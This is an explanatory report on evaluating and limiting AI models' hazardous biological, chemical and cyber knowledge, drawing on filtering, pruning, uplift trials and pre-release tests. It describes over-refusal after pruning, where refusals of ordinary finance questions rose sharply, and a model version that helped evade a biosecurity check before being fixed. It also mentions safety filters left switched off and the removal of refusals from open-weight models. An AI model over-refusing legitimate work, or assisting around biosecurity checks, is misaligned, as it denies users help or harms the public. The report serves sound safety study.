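Removing knowledge from a model can increase the harm it causes through mistakes. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, correctness fell by a factor of ten or more. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Nobody would filter all of medicine out of a health chatbot, but a narrower filter could do similar damage on a smaller scale, for example by removing the toxicology behind advice on accidental poisoning.

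Models that know less about a hazardous subject might also refuse less precisely, but the results of two experiments seem to conflict on this. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The models that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. Lee and colleagues found that models refused more selectively when they knew more about the hazardous subject.

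Lee and colleagues put a special marker before hazardous sentences during training, then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker, so users should get refusals. This method protects only closed models, because the model still has the hazardous knowledge. In open-ended tests, the model refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of harmless virology questions. With ordinary refusal training, the rates were 94.7% and 48.2%.

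To test whether knowledge was responsible, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazard knowledge also concentrated their refusals more on hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of released models, but it isn't conclusive, because wrong answers in the training data could make refusals less selective for reasons other than reduced knowledge.

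The two results are compatible if one task needed a finer distinction than the other. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate medicine from everything else, and unfamiliar words were enough to do that. The same models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Separating hazardous virology from harmless virology is similarly fine-grained and probably requires some knowledge of virology.

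Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* discusses earlier experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to manipulate. It suggests that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but can be abusive without them, so removing abusive examples may only remove its ability to recognise abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

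### Training on a profession's own rules

Another kind of experiment leaves knowledge alone and changes safety training. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu and colleagues trained models directly on written policies, since a profession usually has a code of conduct long before anyone has collected examples of safe answers. The method has four steps:

1. A strong model reads the policy and writes requests that would break it.
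2. The model in training answers each request, and a copy that can see the policy answers it too.
3. The researchers keep the requests for which the policy makes the most difference.
4. The model learns to choose each next token as the copy would, but without seeing the policy.

For the third step, they calculate

*s* = (average log-probability of the model's own answer) − (average log-probability of the copy's answer),

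using the probabilities that the model assigns without the policy. If the averages are −0.5 and −2.0, *s* is 1.5. A high value means that the model finds the policy-guided answer unnatural and has more to learn from it.

Wu and colleagues ran experiments on Qwen2.5-7B for three professions, using the American Medical Association's principles for doctors, the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers and the CFA Institute's code for financial analysts. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 (safest) to 5.

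| Field and test | General safety training only | After PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedSafetyBench | 1.753 | 1.100 |
| Law, GuardSet-X | 3.942 | 2.083 |
| Finance, GuardSet-X | 4.294 | 2.212 |
| Finance, TRIDENT | 1.926 | 1.132 |

Knowledge barely changed. Accuracy on the medical exam MedQA fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, and the score on a finance test stayed at 42%. The model still answered 99.3% of harmless finance requests. Conventional training on examples of safe answers caused larger drops, to 46.0% on MedQA and 85.6% compliance with harmless finance requests.

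Safe behaviour in a specialised field can therefore improve greatly without any rise in knowledge. This supports the view that models lack training in specialised harms, and it fits the earlier finding that equally knowledgeable models can behave very differently. It doesn't favour either reading, because both concern abilities.

The size of the improvement is less certain. MedSafetyBench is based on the same medical principles as the policy used for training, so the model was in effect trained for that particular test. The original model also scored very differently on the two finance tests, 4.294 and 1.926, so it is hard to say how unsafe it was before training.

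The comparison with general safety training is also incomplete. The starting model had only its developer's general training, and Wu and colleagues did not match the amount of further training. They trained another copy on a general policy based on guidance from a US standards agency. The average success rate of harmful requests on four general tests fell from 31.5% to 7.0%, while scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. But they did not test this copy in medicine, law or finance. If it had done nearly as well there as the specialised versions, the professional codes would have added little beyond the effect of extra training.

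### Removing the weights behind one kind of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested more directly whether different harms share a mechanism. They looked for the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers, set them to zero (pruning), and measured what else the model could no longer do.

To find the weights, they used the loss *L*, which is higher when the model considers a given harmful answer less likely. For each weight *w*, they estimated

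change in *L* if *w* becomes zero ≈ −*w* × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*).

A large positive change means the weight helps produce the harmful answer. The researchers pruned the weights with the largest positive changes, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They pruned only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

They then identified weights using examples of one kind of harm and tested how pruning them affected another, after removing examples that belonged to both. Pruning the malware weights substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Transfer was strong between almost all pairs of the five categories, which also included privacy violations. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably but hardly overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

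Different kinds of harmful answers therefore depend partly on the same mechanisms, so safety training that weakens these mechanisms for one harm could also weaken them for others. This would help explain why, in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment, safety training on harassment alone prevented more than half of a small model's harmful chemical and biological answers.

Pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, and further training largely restored their ability to answer them, so the shared machinery is not hazard knowledge. When the researchers tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, trivia scores and harmful answers declined together. Facts in a trained model thus seem hard to separate from its other abilities, as the deep reading suggests, even though filtering the data before training can keep some facts out with little effect on those abilities.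 Both findings can be true, because a model may need separate data to learn two subjects and still store them in overlapping weights. Trivia is also much broader than hazardous biology, so a narrower set of facts might be easier to remove.

Pruning also affected harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 2.3% of ordinary financial-advice questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. Two Qwen models usually still answered but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues chose finance because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. Caution can evidently spread from harmful requests to legitimate ones on related topics, which would be a serious drawback in medicine or chemistry.

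The benefit is less certain for expert harms. All five categories are everyday harms that safety training usually covers, and that training appears to create much of the separation. When the researchers limited the drop in trivia accuracy to five points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 47.5% in the version without safety training. If safety training concentrates the harms it covers in a small set of weights, harms it rarely covers may remain outside that set.

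The pruning method also spares any weight that matters for ordinary tasks. A hateful message differs from most useful writing, but a dangerous chemistry answer in technical language may look almost exactly like a legitimate one and rely on the same weights. If so, pruning would leave the model's ability to write such answers largely intact. Researchers could test this by pruning weights identified from everyday harms, giving the model technical requests like those in SoSBench, and having chemists grade any answers it still gives.

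## Trials with people and checks in the laboratory

Experts can judge whether an answer looks usable, but only a trial with people can show whether anyone can use it. Such trials measure uplift, the improvement that comes from having the model, so they need a control group that does the same task without it. In one biology trial, 68.8% of beginners with access to chatbots grew human cells in a laboratory, compared with 55.3% of those who had only the internet, a difference of 13.5 percentage points. Researchers also need to decide at random who gets the model. If people chose for themselves, the most able might pick the chatbot, and the effect of their skill would be mistaken for uplift.

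Uplift can be a difference or a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per 100 people. A rise from 50% to 75% adds 25 successes, though the ratio is only 1.5. If scores cannot exceed 100%, a higher baseline also lowers the largest possible ratio. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that Anthropic set one danger threshold for Claude Opus 4 at five times an internet baseline of 25%. That would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale.

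### Beginners in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on uplift took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biology-related subjects. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial mainly measured how much they could help rather than how well filters would have blocked that help.

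Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The tasks stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each sample came from.

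The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two success rates on the main outcome did not differ significantly. Their ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That depends on what counts as large, because the interval includes a rise from 6.6% to 17%.

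The trial had little chance of detecting a smaller effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Given the internet group's observed success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 12%.

Some results suggested a modest benefit. The chatbot group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. In the four tasks after the liquid-measuring one, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

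The difference in growing cells was significant only among participants who attended regularly (*p* = 0.025, compared with 0.059 for all participants). Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the test was one-sided, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and excluding dropouts partly undoes the random assignment.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Chatbot users rated the chatbots as less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, and those who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

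### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Their analysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, used the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The finding suggests that the low success rates were not due only to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. If they were, a more knowledgeable chatbot would not help much.

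Before doing any laboratory work in the DNA-joining task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 chatbot users as having requested the right pieces, but a closer look showed that many of them had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the DNA-joining task | Chatbot users remaining |
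|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 |

Twelve of 56 people succeeded, which would put the success rate for the hands-on work at 21%. Among the 29 who could have succeeded, the rate was 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice could explain a good part of the failure that others had attributed to poor laboratory skills.

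Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since the trial, so its result is not reassuring about current models.

### Larger gains at a computer

Trials done entirely at a computer avoid the problem of hand skills, and the early ones found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet. A RAND exercise also found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a model.

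A trial with mid-2025 models found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 beginners. Ten had no science background and did the written problems, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one coding task each.

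Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, though most of the evidence on written problems comes from only ten people.

Beginners with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, beginners with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and beginners without models 5.1%. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time.

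The models often scored higher alone than the beginners who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2% and the beginners with models scored 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found questions from that test online, which may explain some of this advantage.

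Models gave no detectable advantage on a long virology problem, where beginners scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the benefit the models could provide. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information. The problem tests that idea imperfectly, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

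Safeguards did not seem to hinder participants much. In their written responses, 89.6% of those with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This is a weaker measure than counting refusals, because participants may not mention every refusal.

This trial found large gains and the laboratory trial did not, although both used models of the same generation, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. The tasks explain more of the difference than the models do, but the divide is not simply between computer work and laboratory work. On a coding task that involved designing pieces of DNA, people with models scored 77.8% and people without them 16.7%. In the laboratory trial, chatbot users often failed at choosing pieces of DNA, which was also computer work. The coders knew how to program and had a well-defined problem, whereas the laboratory beginners had to work out what to ask.

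Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI help than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Chan and colleagues also warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study.

### Agents and a laboratory robot

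A model that works as an agent doesn't depend on a beginner to ask the right question. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software tools and three tasks. Two, designing pieces of DNA and writing instructions for a liquid-handling robot, relied on well-documented methods. The third was a dual-use problem with no published solution, which called for new reasoning about DNA data. Each model attempted each task ten times. For comparison, 9 to 13 biologists did each task without AI, with up to five hours to finish.

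| Average score | DNA design | Robot instructions | Unpublished problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% | refused all |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 90% | refused all |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 100% | refused all |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 93% | refused over 90% |
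| Experts | 33% | 20% | 22% |

The scores leave out refusals, so they measure what a model can do when it complies. On DNA design, this removes more than half of the attempts by Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

The four models that seldom refused averaged 85% on DNA design, 70% on the robot task and 55% on the unpublished problem. The experts did about as well on the unpublished problem as on the robot task, so the unpublished problem may be harder for models in particular. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods well but are weaker at conceptual leaps. That is reasonable for these four, but the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test refused the unpublished problem, so we can't tell from these data whether they share the weakness.

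The models' large lead over the experts is also somewhat inflated, because everyone had to solve the tasks by writing code. A biologist would normally use a dedicated DNA design program, and some of the experts' errors were programming mistakes. A model that improved only at programming would therefore score higher here too.

The researchers checked the result of the robot task in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for joining DNA from a standard commercial kit, and all three experiments produced the correct DNA. A person gave the model the supplier's instructions, told it where the materials were and passed back error messages. The model usually fixed the errors immediately.

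Three successes out of three are encouraging, but the 95% interval includes success rates as low as 29%. All three involved the same model and the same routine procedure. The researchers did not run the same check for the DNA design task or the unpublished problem.

### What written tests leave out

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, reviewed how eight AI companies evaluated biological risk. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP because it asks about practical laboratory problems and its answers are meant to be impossible to find online. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. They also criticised the part of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, that asks models to find errors deliberately added to published procedures, because an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

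Even good troubleshooting questions do not test whether someone has steady hands, can recognise healthy cells or can obtain expensive equipment without attracting attention. A high score is therefore hard to interpret, as with WMDP. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations could not rule out the danger.

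Newer written tests have the same limitation. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) scores plans for laboratory work with DNA partly by using a simulator, which cannot reproduce all the variation in materials, handling and growth that a scientist would meet.

Some researchers doubt that these gaps offer much protection. Ho and Berg note that expert virologists do not seem to rank hand skills far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They argue from examples, which can show that a model gives good guidance but not how many people could follow it or how many would have managed without it.

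Automation could also do some of the work that beginners find hard. Chan and colleagues describe a system of AI agents and a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In another case, junior researchers edited genes with help from a specialised AI system.

Both examples used proper equipment, however, and someone must still buy materials, load the robot and notice when something has gone wrong. Automation would probably help an organised group with a laboratory sooner than a person working alone. Better models could also narrow the gap by giving fewer wrong instructions, and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that this has already begun.

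### The public and medical chatbots

In healthcare, a University of Oxford team tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the person who needs it. They gave 1,298 people in Britain scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine.

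Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's news release, gives these results.

| Result | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group, and may have done worse at identifying conditions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools named the right problem more than 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for chatbot users, a statistically significant difference.

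The models' lack of knowledge was clearly not the main obstacle to naming the condition. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), users often didn't know what information to give, and small changes in wording could produce very different answers. The models also mixed good and bad advice, which users found hard to tell apart.

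In one scenario, the patient had a dangerous bleed around the brain. When one participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", GPT-4o correctly advised seeking help at once. When another described a "terrible headache", the same model suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked how quickly the pain came on.

Choosing what to do was harder even for the models alone, which got it wrong more than four times in ten, so perfect communication would not have made their advice safe. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose better and ask more useful questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be more frightened and describe it less clearly.

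### From test scores to harm

A model's test score can badly overestimate what an untrained person will achieve with it. Participants in the Oxford study identified a condition about a third as often as the models did alone, and the beginners on the molecular biology test scored about half as high as the models. This gap gives some protection against misuse, but it is dangerous for patients, who may trust a model that passes medical exams more than its advice deserves.

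The size of the gap depends on who is using the model and for what. The doctors in the NOHARM trial, for example, wrote better plans with a model's help. In cybersecurity, an agent can carry out an attack itself, so success may not depend on a beginner understanding advice or doing laboratory work correctly. The disappointing results of laboratory beginners are therefore no reason to expect a similar gap for cyberattacks. None of these trials tested hazardous chemistry, where the relative importance of knowledge, skill and materials could be different.

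Even large uplift would not translate directly into harm, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and the luck not to be caught. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made people five times as successful. These forecasts are informed opinion rather than measurement. They imply that harm would rise much less than proportionally with uplift, although doubling the risk of an outbreak would still be very serious.

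The trials also lag behind the models. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The time is a bigger problem than the money, since LAB-Bench cost more to develop, about $2.9 million. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were at least six months old. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies regularly, perhaps every six months, but at the present pace the studies would overlap.

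## Repeated testing of released models

Trials with people take too long to repeat for every new model, but evaluators can rerun a written test or a refusal test within days. Running the same tests on each release shows how fast hazard knowledge is rising and whether safeguards are keeping up.

### Passing the expert baseline

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. For chemistry and biology, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The questions are open-ended, so a model can't find clues in the wording of answer options, as it can on WMDP.

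People with a relevant PhD or similar professional experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and AISI reports each model's score relative to these baselines. In biology, models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022, first overtook them at the start of 2024 and scored up to 60% above them in 2025. Even the best model therefore got only about 61% of the marks (38% × 1.6).

Models also outscored the experts in chemistry, but by a smaller margin. Part of the difference may arise because the margins are relative to the experts' scores, which were higher in chemistry. A model that scored 60% in both subjects would be 58% above the expert baseline in biology but only 25% above it in chemistry.

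AISI's charts plot the best score so far, which can never fall. This is a sensible way to follow the most capable model available to a user, but it doesn't show how a typical model scores, and it hides any new release that scores worse than an older one. The best score also tends to rise as more models come out, even if the average model isn't improving.

Laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers, so AISI also asked models to write step-by-step laboratory plans. It scored each plan from 1 to 10 for feasibility. Plans that scored below 5 were missing at least one essential component. Models first wrote feasible plans in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. The best models were up to 90% better than experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

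In a separate comparison, non-experts wrote plans for a virology task, and the odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high (interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those with access to advanced models as for those with only the internet. Depending on how often the internet group succeeded, this could mean a rise in the success rate from 10% to 34%, for example, or from 50% to 82%. Writing a feasible plan is also easier than carrying it out, and beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed no significant benefit from chatbots on the main outcome.

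Some safeguards improved over the same period. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but finding a weakness in the safeguards against biological misuse took experts about 40 times as much effort in one model as in another released six months earlier. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, protection varied greatly with the developer, the type of request and whether the weights were open.

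### Concordia AI's risk index

AISI reports capability and safeguards separately, whereas Concordia AI combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control over AI.

A simplified index, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, shows how such a combination behaves:

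index = capability × (1 − safety).

An index of this kind rises when a model becomes more capable but no safer. For example, a model with a capability of 50 and a safety of 0.6 would have an index of 20. If its successor had a capability of 60 and the same safety, the index would be 24, a rise of 20% although the successor behaved no worse. Safety would have to improve to about 0.67 to bring the index back to 20.

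Concordia AI's report for the third quarter of 2025 found that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures describe the riskiest model so far, not the average. The index has no natural unit and does not account for attackers, materials or defences, so a 38% rise does not mean that a biological attack became 38% more likely.

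The separate tests are easier to interpret. In cybersecurity, the best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on WMDP's questions and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws. In chemistry, WMDP scores rose only slightly and refusal rates hardly improved, which fits the smaller rise in the chemical index.

Refusal rates varied widely between models and between tests.

| Refusal test | Models that refused over 80% | Models with low refusal rates |
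|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval, biology | 40% | 35% refused less than half |
| SoSBench, biology | 15% | 35% refused less than a fifth |
| SoSBench, chemistry | 30% | 25% refused less than two-fifths |

More than twice as many models passed 80% on one biology test as on the other. A combined safety score, and any index calculated from it, therefore depends heavily on which refusal tests it includes.

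Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores. Concordia AI also found that most models on its "Risk Pareto Frontier" were reasoning models. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe, so the most capable model is always on it, however safe it is. The frontier would therefore contain many reasoning models even if they were somewhat safer than the rest. The similar average safety scores are better evidence that the extra capability did not bring extra safety.

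Developers differed in how their models' risk changed. The index stayed low in all four areas throughout the year for the GPT and Claude families. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, it rose and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas, while for Tencent's Hunyuan models it rose steeply in biology. Rising capability evidently does not necessarily raise the index if a developer improves safety quickly enough.

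Open-weight and closed models had broadly similar safety scores, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. But users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its capability score is a better guide to long-term risk than the index.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains difficult questions, some with images, that are meant to test tacit knowledge of virology. The expert baseline is 21.6%, and the best models now score about 61%.

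A question can have several correct options, and a model must choose all of them and no others, so scores look low even for people who know a lot. Suppose each question listed five statements and a person judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 74% of the statements would get only about 22% of the questions fully right (0.74⁵), while someone who was right about 91% of them would get about 62%. The gap between the experts and the best models is large, but it doesn't necessarily mean the models know three times as much.

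The format also makes guessing much less useful, because random answers to five such statements would all be correct once in 32 tries, compared with once in four on WMDP. VCT therefore still separates models that all score near the top on easier tests.

In addition to VCT, SecureBio publishes a dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies and includes a Bio Capabilities Index. The index uses the same method as Epoch AI's index of general capability, based on Ho, Denain and colleagues' formula with terms for capability, difficulty and slope. Evaluators can therefore compare models that were given different tests and examine whether a model's biology capability has advanced faster than its general capability.

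But one number can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the index includes two tests with a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. If its successor scores 80% and 20%, it has improved on the easier test and got worse on the harder one, but the best single estimate of its capability is still 1.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: uneven changes in biology

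A similar mixture appeared in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio had tested it for about three weeks before the release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes results for several versions built on the same underlying model, with different safeguards switched on.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | about 61%, up roughly 3 points |
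| VCT-v2, designed to resist shortcuts | about 61%, up roughly 3 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | modest improvement |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | lower |
| World-Class Biology, on highly specialised knowledge | lower |
| Evading a biosecurity check, all safeguards off | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's equal scores on the two versions of VCT are some reassurance that it wasn't relying on shortcuts in the older one. The model also did well at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. With its biological safeguards removed, it scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across these tasks, exceeding the published performance in some cases.

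SecureBio concludes that the model remained highly capable but did not make a distinct leap in biology. It was very strong elsewhere, completing AISI's Zero Energy cyber range in every run. On the deep reading of general capability, we would expect progress in every subject at once, so the uneven biology results count against that reading, but only slightly, because GPT-6 Astra had also solved Zero Energy and the two models are close in ability. Biology scores have risen along with almost everything else over several years, but between two neighbouring releases, a developer's choice of training data can easily matter more than that trend.

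Written tests can also miss weaknesses in originality. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of the model without safeguards would suggest dangerous ideas in response to short, open-ended prompts. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the experts reported that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. This resembles the result on ABC-Bench, where models were better at applying established methods than at solving an unpublished problem. However, the experts were imitating a non-specialist looking for ideas, and a specialist who already had an idea might get more from the same model.

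### Why refused answers don't count

SecureBio excludes refused answers from its knowledge test scores. If refusals counted as wrong answers, stronger safeguards would make a model look less knowledgeable, much as SciGuard's random answers did with GPT-4. A later version with weaker safeguards would then appear to know much more, even if its knowledge had not changed.

Excluding refusals can introduce a different error if a model doesn't refuse at random. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, but refuses 30 of them.

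| Questions the model refuses | Score if refusals count as wrong | Score if refusals are excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A random 30 | 42% | 60% |
| 30 it would have got right | 30% | 43% |
| 30 it would have got wrong | 60% | 86% |

Excluding refusals recovers the true 60% only in the first case. If a model mostly refuses the most hazardous questions, and these are also the hardest, the corrected score will be too high.

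The most reliable way to deal with refusals is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio a "railfree" version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with no biological safeguards in the model or around it. All four versions on SecureBio's virology chart scored between about 59% and 62%, so the correction for refusals probably did not distort this result much.

### A weakness hidden by filters

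SecureBio also measured how often the different versions refused requests for help evading a biosecurity check. The earlier OpenAI models it had tested before release refused all such requests even when the outer filters were off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra did not refuse them all.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Outer filters off, first version | 2.1% |
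| Outer filters off, updated version | 100% |
| All versions with full public safeguards | 100% |

In some cases where the first version complied, it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless before helping. SecureBio accepts that this reduces the direct risk but warns that the help could still apply to harmful material.

SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. Over that week, the refusal rate with filters off rose from almost zero to 100%. Because the underlying model was the same, this is unusually clear evidence that refusal can change without a matching change in knowledge.

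The updated score is less informative about other kinds of request. OpenAI knew which kind had exposed the weakness, and a model can learn to refuse one kind without responding more safely to related ones. A new set of related requests would better test whether the fix was general.

The public would have seen no difference, because the outer filters blocked all the requests from the start. The model's own refusals matter if someone gets past those filters, or if a company switches them off for a trusted customer. Filters can also be missing by mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web considers this the most serious item in the company's risk report (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The 133 million figure counts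 every conversation that ran without the classifiers, so it doesn't show how many involved anything dangerous.

### One model with two levels of access

Some companies now deliberately release models with the same knowledge but different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the two have identical weights. Fable is for general use, with extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic had earlier restricted Claude Mythos Preview as a whole because of its hacking skill. Releasing two versions lets the public use a model of the same class for most other purposes.

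A hazard-knowledge score for Mythos 5.1 also applies to Fable 5.1, but a refusal score applies only to the version tested. Anthropic therefore states which version it used in each evaluation. It tests Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to measure what the general public would experience. Anyone who stole the weights would get the knowledge without either version's filters.

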